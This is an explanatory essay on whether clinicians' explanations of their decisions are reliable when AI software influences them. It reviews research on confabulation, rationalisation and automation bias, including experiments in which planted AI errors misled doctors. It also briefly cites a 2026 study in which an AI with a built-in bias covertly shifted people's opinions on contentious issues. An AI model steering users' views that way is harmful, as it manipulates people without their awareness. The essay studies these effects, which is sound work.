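The first is false of the doctor who had already put the chance of pneumonia at 78%. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a 2026 study of clinicians using AI, found that the most common form of agreement was like this doctor's, with the AI's output matching an assessment or plan the clinician already had. Less often, clinicians who did not yet have a plan adopted the AI's. In many other cases, clinicians agreed with the AI afterwards but denied that it had influenced them. They may well have been right, but a sceptic won't take their word for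 it, because the dispute is about whether such reports are reliable.

The second premise is harder to assess, because the score and the findings can both contribute. The formula for the weight of advice, rearranged, shows how:

final estimate = initial estimate + weight × (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the doctor prescribes antibiotics whenever the final estimate is at least 50%. In the original case the weight was 0.8, which moved the doctor's estimate from 30% to 70%. If the patient had had no fever, a normal white cell count and a clear X-ray, the doctor's own estimate might have been 5%. With the same weight, the final estimate would be 5 + 0.8 × 75 = 65%, and the patient would still get antibiotics. The original findings therefore raised the final estimate from 65% to 70% but did not change the treatment.

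A more cautious doctor might give the software a weight of 0.5. That doctor's estimate rises from 30% to 55%, and they also prescribe. Without the findings, the estimate would reach only 42.5%, and they would not prescribe. This doctor needed both the score and the findings to prescribe, so citing the findings is a true but incomplete report, and the other doctor might give the same explanation.

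The calculation assumes that the score would have been 80% either way. But if the program used the same X-ray and blood tests, a clear X-ray and a normal white cell count would probably have lowered its score too. In that case the findings helped cause even the first doctor's decision, through the program, and the second premise is strictly false. The doctor gets no credit for this, though, because the findings would have affected the score in the same way if the doctor had never opened the chart.

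The doctor who rechecked the X-ray is a better counterexample. The score prompted the doctor to look at the film again, but the doctor used the film to decide whether the diagnosis stood. The standard explanation gives this doctor too little credit because it leaves out the most impressive part, that the doctor considered heart failure and ruled it out.

Some evidence suggests that reasons can accompany a decision without contributing much to it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), an experiment on moral dilemmas, found that people thought advice more plausible when it came with an argument, but the argument didn't make the advice more influential. Moral dilemmas, unlike clinical decisions, involve no test results, so this is at most a hint about medicine.

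Whether the explanation presents the findings as the cause of the diagnosis depends mostly on the question. If the patient asks, "Do I really need these?", the fever and the shadow are a good answer, and the doctor is making no claim about what came first. The same is true of a note that lists the findings under "pneumonia" for the next clinician. But if a board asks, "How did you arrive at the diagnosis?", a doctor who gives the same answer is claiming that the findings led to it. If the doctor knows that the score mattered and leaves it out, the answer misleads the board even though nothing in it is false.

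A bigger problem for the sceptic is showing that the first two premises are true. A board can't use the argument unless it already knows that the software caused the decision and the findings didn't, and if it knows that, it has no need to study the explanation. But the sceptic can make a weaker claim that is harder to answer. A doctor who had copied the software could have given the same explanation, so the explanation may do little to distinguish that doctor from one who checked. How much it helps depends on how likely each doctor would be to give it.

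### Does it matter if everyone does it?

Hatherley and colleagues support their point that people's explanations are often inaccurate too by citing *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). In that paper, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues suspect that people hold AI to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the argument that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, so it is a mistake to demand more transparency from it. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also argue that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms.

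That dispute is about software, and the comparison is a weak defence of doctors' explanations because it grants that they are often inaccurate. People's reliance on these explanations does not strengthen the defence much. Young (2022) reports on research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people wrongly believe they understand how others make decisions, so the reliance may itself be a mistake. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, disputes the strength of the evidence against human self-reports. If Stafford is right, doctors' explanations may be more accurate than the comparison implies, but the comparison would then do less to excuse the software.

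Hatherley and colleagues argue more convincingly that inaccurate explanations can still be useful. They cite an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when their AI software included heat maps. The heat maps made experts more likely to follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. They also cite a study by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a program's output would change if its input changed.

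A doctor's explanation could be put to the same kind of test. If the doctor says the shadow was decisive, a colleague should be able to predict that the doctor wouldn't have prescribed antibiotics if the film had been clear. This prediction would be wrong for the doctor who searched the chart for support.

Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a note about a manager who rejects a proposed upgrade, citing a lack of money. Money really is short, which is a good justification for refusing, but the manager's actual reason is a worry about how the upgrade would affect their own role. The manager would have refused even if there had been plenty of money, so anyone who tried to raise funds would be wasting their time. They support this point by citing Babic and Cohen (2023), who call the usual explanation algorithms "insincere-by-design".

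### Is a good justification enough?

One response is to stop asking for the real reasons. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu argue that people can trust an AI model they can't explain, as long as it is justifiable, because a justification needs only normative reasons. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (2026) similarly speculates that if human reasoning is often justification after the fact, it matters less whether a system's reasoning is authentic than whether somebody can verify the output.

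That paper is about written decision rules, which a computer can check against fixed constraints. A diagnosis of pneumonia is harder to check, but a colleague can still reread the film. If the shadow is real and nothing else explains it, the antibiotics were justified, whether the clinician or the algorithm suggested them first. For a patient who needed antibiotics, it probably matters only that the decision was justified.

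A medical board also has to consider the next patient, for whom the software's 80% may be wrong. A doctor with an excellent justification for a correct decision might still have accepted an incorrect one. The justification doesn't show whether they would have, because it concerns the evidence for pneumonia in this patient, not what the doctor would have done with different evidence.

### Rationalisation as a way of learning

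Cushman's more ambitious defence is that rationalisation is a "useful fiction" through which people learn from their own behaviour. Much behaviour comes from instinct, habit and social norms rather than reasoning. Evolution, experience and culture have shaped those influences, so they carry information that the person may never have put into words. After acting on one of them, the person works out which beliefs and desires would have made the action rational, then adopts them. Cushman calls the account a fiction because those beliefs didn't cause the action, but he considers it useful because they are, on average, true.

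One of his examples is a Fijian taboo against eating certain kinds of seafood while pregnant or nursing. Most of the forbidden species are toxic, but mothers generally avoid them because of the taboo, without knowing exactly what the danger is. A mother who rationalised her own behaviour might correctly conclude that the seafood was dangerous, and could then work out that she shouldn't feed it to sick people either.

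Similarly, an experienced emergency doctor might feel uneasy about a patient, order a test, and afterwards realise that the patient was too breathless to finish a sentence. The breathlessness may not have prompted the test, but it is a sign worth knowing and teaching. A doctor might learn from software in the same way, by asking what could explain a surprising output of 80%, finding a faint shadow on the image, and knowing where to look next time.

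Cushman says that if people rationalised only their errors, the errors would spread from their actions to their beliefs. So if the software's 80% is wrong, the doctor may learn to see pneumonia in a harmless smudge. The effect can also last, because a justification that didn't cause one decision may help to cause similar ones later, as *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) points out, drawing on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. *Rationalization in the pejorative sense* (2020), one of the critical replies that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with Cushman's article, objects that he isn't describing the typical form of rationalisation and that his account obscures some of its harmful consequences.

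Even where Cushman is right, rationalising a decision helps only with the doctor's later ones. His account also suggests why a rationalisation can sound so convincing. When people look for a belief that would explain what they did, they should favour one that was already plausible. Someone who recoils from a snake concludes that snakes are dangerous, not that they shoot crossbows. Similarly, a doctor looking for a reason to diagnose pneumonia will choose fever, because it is well known that pneumonia causes fever. Fever will sound like a good reason whether or not it influenced the decision.

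### Looking for reasons and finding none

The defence that comes closest to answering the sceptic is that looking for reasons is itself a check. A doctor who accepts the 80% and opens the chart to find support might well think again on seeing a normal temperature, a normal white cell count and a clear X-ray. Schwitzgebel and Ellis agree that even highly motivated reasoners may have to abandon a conclusion if they can't find a minimally plausible justification for it.

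How well a search for reasons checks a diagnosis depends on how easily the doctor could find support for a wrong one. Suppose five findings suggest pneumonia, but each also occurs, independently of the others, in half of breathless patients who don't have it. If the doctor accepts any one finding as support, 31 out of 32 of those patients, or about 97%, will have it. Requiring all five reduces this to 1 out of 32, but the doctor will also miss a lot of real pneumonia. Real findings aren't independent, and nobody reads a chart this mechanically, but the example shows that a search for reasons can be a strict test or hardly a test at all, depending on what the doctor would accept.

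What the doctor looks for also matters. In the German study, white cell count and fever did little to distinguish right diagnoses from wrong ones, so a doctor who looks for those two findings will catch few mistakes. A doctor who asks what else could be making the patient breathless, and examines the ankles, is more likely to discover that the software is wrong. If the ankles are normal, that doctor may still write down only the fever, the white cell count and the shadow.

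## How well doctors know what drove their decisions

Suppose the doctor in the pneumonia case tells the medical board, as accurately as possible, what led them to prescribe the antibiotics. The board still has to decide how far to trust the answer, because people who confabulate also believe what they say. Psychologists have studied this problem by changing something that affects people's choices, or by working out statistically what affected them, and then asking them for their reasons.

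### Stockings, detergents and a job applicant

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed earlier experiments and added several small ones. In one, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

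They describe an unpublished experiment that is closer to the case of the doctor looking at the 80%. Sixty students guessed how people had behaved, on average, in three psychology experiments. Some of them first learned how one supposedly random participant had behaved, as an anchor. The anchor had a huge effect on the guesses in some cases and none in others. The students reported relying on it moderately in every case, so their reports didn't show whether it had affected their guesses.

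Nisbett and Wilson think that people asked to explain a choice work out what would plausibly cause such a choice and give that as their answer, without looking inward at all. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read an application for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would affect a rating.

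The readers were right about their reasons when the real cause was one that anybody would have guessed. When they judged the applicant's intelligence, their reports closely matched the real effects, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship), but the outsiders' guesses matched just as well, at 0.98. When the readers judged how much they liked her, how sympathetic she would be and how flexible she would be, their correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about equally badly.

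Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a report should count as self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. The explanation in the pneumonia case would probably fail this test, because a colleague who knew only the diagnosis could have guessed that the doctor would cite fever, a raised white cell count and a shadow.

The experiments have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson point out themselves. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have sounded silly. An explanation can also be true even if it leaves out an influence. In another experiment, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, with "Tide" as the expected answer. Across eight such tests, the word pairs doubled the share of people who gave the expected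 answer from 10% to 20%. Hardly anyone mentioned the word pairs, and people said things like "My mother uses Tide". But about half of those who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway, and their explanations may have been true.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy paper, makes a more basic objection to the way people have used the stockings experiment. It argues that introspection is about the process of deciding, while the experiment tested whether people knew the causes of that process. A shopper might know that she compared all four pairs and liked the last one best, without knowing why she liked it best. Similarly, a doctor might know that they went back to the X-ray and considered heart failure, but not that the 80% had made the shadow look more convincing. If the paper is right, doctors may be better at reporting whether they checked the software's answer than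 how much it swayed them.

### Explaining a choice they hadn't made

The stockings experiment shows a pattern in a group, but any one shopper might have picked the right-hand pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had picked it. For three of the 15, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

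People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting the swaps they mentioned in an interview afterwards raises the figure to at most 26%. People noticed slightly more swaps when they had as long as they liked to choose, but not when the faces looked quite different from each other.

Some of the explanations were demonstrably false because they cited a feature that only the swapped-in face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. A few people gave reasons that fitted only the face they had actually chosen, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Raters who didn't know which explanations were for swapped faces found them just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others.

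Johansson and colleagues suggest that confabulation may be the norm even when nobody has swapped anything. Their experiment can't establish this, because true and false accounts can sound alike, and a doctor who prescribed antibiotics at least knows that they did so. But it does show that a board shouldn't treat detail and confidence as signs that an explanation is true.

Professional experience may not help people recognise what drove their decisions. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked estate agents and students to value a house after showing them a manipulated listing price. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) reports that the price influenced the agents, who had on average seven to nine years' experience, as heavily as it did the students. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's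 features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

Some of the agents may have known that the listing price influenced them but not said so, because admitting it would look unprofessional. A doctor explaining a diagnosis to a medical board has the same incentive to play down the software's influence.

### When people do know their reasons

Recent experiments have found much greater self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), US adults made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. Each option was described by nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, people rated how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these ratings and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies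 of homes, and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists asked to predict the result for homes had expected 0.44.

Some of that accuracy was easy to achieve, because around half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute and just had to name it. Without them, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. People also passed Nisbett and Wilson's test by describing their own weights more accurately than observers did, even though the observers saw all of the person's choices and earned a bonus for accuracy. The observers' average correlation was lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

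These results conflict with the older ones less than they seem to. Everything meant to influence the choices was on the screen and was an acceptable reason for choosing a home or a film. The experiment included no influence like the position of the stockings or the estate agents' listing price. The researchers had also told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose.

In the pneumonia case, the fever is a reason the doctor can give openly and respectably, like the size of the kitchen. The software's 80% may or may not be that kind of reason. A doctor who treats it as one more test result may know quite well how much it counted, but one who believes a good clinician shouldn't need it is in the same position as the estate agents.

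### What general practitioners said and what they did

In 1993, Evans, Harries and colleagues asked 35 general practitioners in and around Plymouth, in south-west England, how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to each of 130 imaginary patients (*General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*). A computer showed the doctors 13 facts about each patient, including cholesterol level, blood pressure, occupation and personality, but gave no advice. The doctors answered by clicking on a line running from 0% to 100%.

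The researchers fitted an equation to each doctor's answers:

likelihood of prescribing = constant + w₁ × cholesterol + w₂ × blood pressure + … + w₁₃ × personality

The researchers put the facts on a common scale, so a weight (w) of 0 means the fact made no difference, while a weight near 1 or −1 means almost nothing else mattered. Together the weights make up the doctor's tacit policy. They are easier to work out with imaginary patients than with real ones. Older people tend to have higher blood pressure, for example, so with real patients it can be hard to tell whether age or blood pressure affected the doctor. The researchers avoided this problem by generating the facts more or less at random.

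After the last patient, a researcher went through the 13 facts with each doctor. The doctor said whether each fact had made them more or less likely to prescribe, and rated its importance from 0 to 10. These answers are the doctor's stated policy. The table compares stated policy with the weights for some of the facts, and its last column counts a doctor only if the weight was statistically significant.

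| Fact about the patient | GPs who said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | GPs whom it measurably made more likely to prescribe (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Patient favoured treatment | 27 | 16 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |
| Family history of coronary heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Evidence of arteriosclerosis (hardened arteries) | 28 | 6 |
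| Being male | 25 | 5 |

The doctors each claimed to have used about ten of the 13 facts on average, while the equations detected the influence of about four, counting influences in either direction. So even if the doctors had claimed every influence the equations detected, more than half of the facts they claimed to have used had no measurable influence on their decisions.

The claims did have some basis. Seven doctors in the group passed the statistical test for an influence of family history, whereas about one would have passed by chance if it had influenced nobody. A real influence can also be too small to detect in 130 patients. But the doctors greatly overrated family history. They typically rated it 7 out of 10, the same as diabetes, which had more than twice its average weight. They rated the patient's attitude to treatment only 6, although its average weight was nearly three times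 that of family history.

Evans and colleagues suggest that the doctors knew these risk factors were medically important but couldn't weigh so many at once. If so, their stated policies describe what they meant to do. But the doctors weren't just repeating textbook knowledge. Smoking raises the risk of heart disease, yet 19 doctors said they were less likely to treat smokers, and 11 measurably were. Some said they withheld the drug to push patients to quit smoking.

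### Why denials were more reliable than claims

Doctors were usually right when they said that a fact had made no difference to their decision, but a fact they said had mattered a great deal could have had anything from no effect to a substantial one. On this evidence, "I ignored the patient's occupation" is more trustworthy than "I took the family history into account".

Doctors who denied using a fact were often right, partly because the average doctor measurably used only four of the 13 facts. A doctor who picked a fact at random and denied using it would have been right about two times in three. Doctors also tended to deny using facts that hardly anyone used. Of the 34 doctors, 24 said that occupation made no difference and 20 said the same of personality, and the equations detected an effect of occupation in only three doctors and of personality in two.

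Doctors therefore can't be assumed to be right when they say the software didn't influence them. The estate agents also denied that the listing price had influenced their valuations, but it had. If a program's score influences most of the doctors who see it, the arithmetic that favoured the Plymouth GPs doesn't support a doctor who denies being influenced. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, many clinicians who agreed with an AI said that it hadn't influenced them, and the Plymouth results give no reason to accept or reject those denials.

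### Looking at a fact and using it

The GPs' claims about what influenced them may have described what they had looked at rather than what they had used. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) reports an experiment in which 30 GPs chose which facts to see about each patient before deciding whether to prescribe. The facts they chose to see were similar to the ones they rated as influential, but neither group much resembled the facts that actually affected their decisions.

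On this account, a doctor who says "I prescribed because of the family history" may be accurately remembering that they looked at it. Likewise, the doctor's mention of fever in the pneumonia case would be fair evidence that they looked at the temperature, but much weaker evidence that it affected the decision.

Even what doctors look at is indirect evidence of what drove their decisions. Harries's doctoral thesis, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (1995), includes an experiment that compared what doctors looked at with what they had rated as important in an earlier task. The two could match because both follow the doctor's idea of what ought to matter. A doctor who knows that fever suggests pneumonia, for example, will tend to check for fever and cite it later, whether or not it affects the diagnosis. Harries found support for this explanation and for the simpler one, that doctors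 report what they were conscious of.

### Could the method be at fault?

An equation that adds up weighted facts may misrepresent how doctors think. Suppose a doctor considers family history only when a patient's cholesterol is very high, as it is for a quarter of the patients. For those patients, a bad family history raises the chance of a prescription by 20 percentage points. Averaged over all patients, the effect is only 5 points, and the equation might miss it. Researchers would then be wrong to doubt the doctor's claim that family history mattered.

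Morris and colleagues make a related criticism of studies from the 1970s and 1980s, which assumed that everyone weighs up all the attributes and adds them together. Only about 40% of their own participants did so, and the rest took shortcuts. But Harries tested whether the equations had made the GPs appear to lack insight, partly by reanalysing the decisions of a later group of doctors, and rejected that explanation. The most common shortcut among the people choosing homes wouldn't explain the Plymouth results either. If a GP had looked only at cholesterol, the equation would have shown that, and the GP would still have been wrong to claim to have used nine other facts.

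Doctors might also know their own policies but be bad at expressing them as marks out of ten. To test this, the researchers asked 32 GPs to pick out their own policies from sets that included other doctors' policies. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports that the GPs were no better at recognising the policy they had stated than the one the researchers had worked out statistically. This comparison alone does not show whether they recognised both well or both badly. Harries concluded that the doctors did not have insight that they were unable to state.

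A more serious difficulty is that the GPs were summarising 130 decisions, whereas a doctor in front of a medical board is explaining one. A GP might correctly remember that hardened arteries were decisive for one patient and still misjudge how much they mattered across all 130. The equations can't be used to check an explanation of a single decision, because they need many decisions to detect any influence. In the experiments with stockings and photographs, people did explain single choices, but those choices had little in common with a diagnosis.

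Using imaginary patients could make doctors' self-knowledge look either worse or better than it is with real ones. The GPs couldn't examine anyone, and had to get through 130 similar cases, which they may have mixed up. But they answered questions about their reasons straight after the task, with a list of the 13 facts in front of them, whereas a doctor may have to explain a real decision months later. Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped with time, as people forget what was in front of them and fall back on what usually causes such decisions.

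### When the influence is an AI

Intensive-care doctors have taken part in an experiment with real AI advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, recruited 86 of them to choose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Each doctor worked through 16 cases on a computer, the first four of them for practice. The remaining cases came in four conditions:

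- the patient's data alone;
- the data plus the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients;
- the data plus doses suggested by an AI system;
- the data plus the AI's doses and an explanation, which listed the five features of the patient that counted most in the system's classification.

Different doctors saw the same patient alongside different kinds of information, so the researchers could measure how much each kind shifted the doses. The AI's suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, and the suggestion with an explanation shifted it by 85. Seeing other doctors' doses shifted it by 70, which could have been due to chance. The AI therefore influenced the doctors, but explaining its suggestion had no detectable additional effect.

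Afterwards, most doctors rated the explanations as not very useful, with averages of about 2 out of 5. These ratings didn't correlate with how closely a doctor had followed the AI's explained dose suggestions. Doctors who were keener on AI in general didn't follow it more closely either. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on what doctors say when judging whether AI explanations work.

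That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment shows less about self-knowledge than it might seem to. A doctor may find an explanation useful because it reveals that the AI relied on something irrelevant, which helps them reject the suggestion. Doctors with perfect insight could therefore have given usefulness ratings that didn't correlate with following the AI. The explanations also had so little effect on average that there may not have been much for the doctors to notice. A more direct test would have been to ask them how far the AI's suggestion had moved their doses.

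Outside medicine, people seem not to notice AI's influence on their opinions. Requarth describes a study from March 2026 in which people wrote short essays on contentious issues, such as the death penalty, while an AI with a built-in bias suggested how to finish their sentences. Their opinions moved towards the AI's bias, and most participants didn't notice. Warning them beforehand made no difference. The participants weren't experts on these issues, and a doctor might more easily spot a bad suggestion about pneumonia. But as Requarth points out, someone can reject a particular suggestion and still not notice that their view of the whole problem has changed.

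Researchers can measure an AI's influence on clinicians without asking them about it. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 15,000 diagnostic decisions by 330 clinicians and trainees, measuring influence by how decisions changed after people saw an AI's answer. Clinicians and the AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but agreement was a poor measure of influence, because people often agree with an AI that hasn't changed their minds. Researchers could also use these measures to check what clinicians say about their decisions. They could record a doctor's first answer, show them the AI's, record the final answer, and then ask whether the AI had made a difference.

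However, recording the first answer might improve the doctor's self-knowledge. A doctor who has typed in 30% and then 70% can hardly overlook the change. Without a record, people can forget that they ever thought differently. In a 1970 experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, students wrote essays against their own views, and their views shifted as a result. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students reported their new opinion as the one they had always held. A doctor could likewise forget the 30% and sincerely tell the board that the case had looked like pneumonia from the start.

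## How often doctors adopt an algorithm's wrong answer

Researchers can learn whether doctors rely on an algorithm, without asking them, by making it give wrong answers. When the algorithm is right, a doctor who assessed the patient well and a doctor who copied the software's answer will give the same diagnosis. If the software says pneumonia but the patient has heart failure, their diagnoses will probably differ.

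Suppose doctors working alone judge 80% of patients correctly. With the software, they copy its answer for some patients and judge the rest alone. If they copy half the time, they will be correct for 90% of the patients the software gets right (50% from copying and 40% from their own judgement), but for only 40% of those it gets wrong. If they always copy, the figures are 100% and 0%. So compared with working alone, always copying raises their accuracy by 20 points when the software is right and lowers it by 80 points when it is wrong.

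The calculation assumes that doctors and software make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to get the same cases wrong, some doctors will give the software's wrong answer without seeing it. In that case, an experiment that only counts how often doctors agree with wrong advice will overstate the software's influence, because the count includes mistakes the doctors would have made anyway. The experiment also needs a group of doctors who see the same cases without the advice.

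### Wrong diagnoses of X-rays and written cases

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 doctors in the US and Canada eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts had written all eight, but the researchers told some doctors that the suggestions came from an AI model and others that they came from an experienced radiologist. The stated source made no detectable difference to the doctors' accuracy.

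About 28% of the 138 radiologists rejected both wrong diagnoses, and about the same share accepted both. Among the other 127 doctors, who worked in internal or emergency medicine and had less training in reading X-rays, 17% rejected both and 42% accepted both. Overall, radiologists accepted wrong advice about half the time, and the other doctors accepted it about 62% of the time.

The scoring suits a study of independence better than one of accuracy, because any doctor who disagreed with a wrong diagnosis got credit, even if they replaced it with another wrong one. But no group read the X-rays without advice, so some doctors might have made the same mistakes anyway. The researchers deliberately included problems in places where doctors often miss them, such as behind the heart.

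Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often. A radiologist who tells a medical board that they are sceptical of AI may be sincere and still have followed its advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

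Three other doctors, who didn't know which group an answer came from, scored each answer's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence cited for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

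Those averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the errors did not affect diagnoses in those three cases, the gap of 14.4 points in first-choice diagnoses becomes about 29 points on the cases that contained errors. It would be larger still among doctors who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. But the comparison group had correct advice rather than none, so part of the gap may come from the benefit of correct advice rather than from harm caused by the errors.

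The marking scheme unusually gives credit for reasons as well as answers. Doctors had to give suitable evidence for and against a diagnosis, so one who accepted a planted error should have struggled to earn the credit for reasons. But the overall score combines the evidence with the diagnosis and the next steps, so its fall doesn't show that the cited evidence got worse. The markers also judged quality and didn't try to tell from the written reasons which doctors had relied on ChatGPT, a task closer to what a medical board has to do.

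### When the first answer is on record

The doctors who read X-rays for Gaube and colleagues saw the advice before giving their own answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) recorded unaided answers first. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated again from the same images with a real AI program's output on the screen. The program was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

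An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the expert switched to the same side of 25% as the AI. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues therefore report an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560).

The chance that an expert with a right answer would abandon it for the program's wrong one must be higher than 7%, because the 560 estimates include every image on which the program was right or the expert was already wrong, and this error was impossible on those images. The AI may not have caused all 38 errors, though, because experts can change their minds unprompted when they look at a borderline image again. A second round without the program would have shown how often that happens.

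The experts' estimates still improved on average. Without a time limit, their typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. The researchers also worked out how much the experts relied on each source:

final estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

Suppose an expert correctly estimates 20% at first, then sees the program's estimate of 40%. Leaving out the constant, their final estimate is 11 + 17.6 = 28.6%, which is on the wrong side of the threshold. The expert hasn't adopted the program's answer and could truthfully say they disagreed with it, but it caused their error.

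The experts had a ten-second countdown for half the images. With the countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight of the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Experts switched from right to wrong equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280, but their wrong answers were further from the truth with it (27.8 points on average, against 19.4).

### Learning from what happens to patients

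A doctor who treats many patients with the same software can also discover that it is wrong by watching how the patients do. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 doctors in all. Each doctor saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI had labelled half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

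The labels had no bearing on whether patients recovered. In one experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the other, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each kind of patient.

| | Drug that worked (105 doctors) | Useless drug (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
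| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The doctors followed the AI's labels when choosing whom to treat, and the labels also affected what they thought they had learned. The labels don't fully explain the useless drug's high ratings, because people tend to credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway. But they made it harder to discover that the drug didn't work. An average doctor gave it to 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, most of whom recovered, leaving only six or seven untreated patients for comparison. That doctor could later say "in my experience it works for these patients" and cite real recoveries, even though the labels had largely determined which recoveries the doctor could cite.

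The doctors knew nothing about the disease, and the label was the only information they had about each patient. Nobody had told them whether the AI was well tested. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may have been sensible given how little the doctors knew, although they think the recoveries should at least have changed the effectiveness ratings. A doctor with a breathless patient can weigh the score against an X-ray and swollen ankles. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a wrong belief persists than of how easily doctors give up their own diagnoses.

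### Doctors who stopped dangerous advice

Intensive-care doctors resisted wrong advice much better in a realistic simulation. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 of them, one at a time, in a mock ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw the doses recommended by a supposed AI, and chose again.

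Two of the six recommendations were dangerous. One was to give much more of the drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose blood pressure was already high and whose heart valves were infected and leaking. The researchers asked doctors whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They either chose to stop or asked for a senior or second opinion on 92% of the unsafe ones. The nurse then made three scripted attempts to change each doctor's mind about one unsafe recommendation, and only two doctors, both junior, changed their minds.

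These doctors accepted 71% of the safe recommendations and 17% of the unsafe ones, so they were about four times as likely to accept a safe recommendation as an unsafe one. By Goldman's test, their agreement was therefore evidence that a recommendation was safe.

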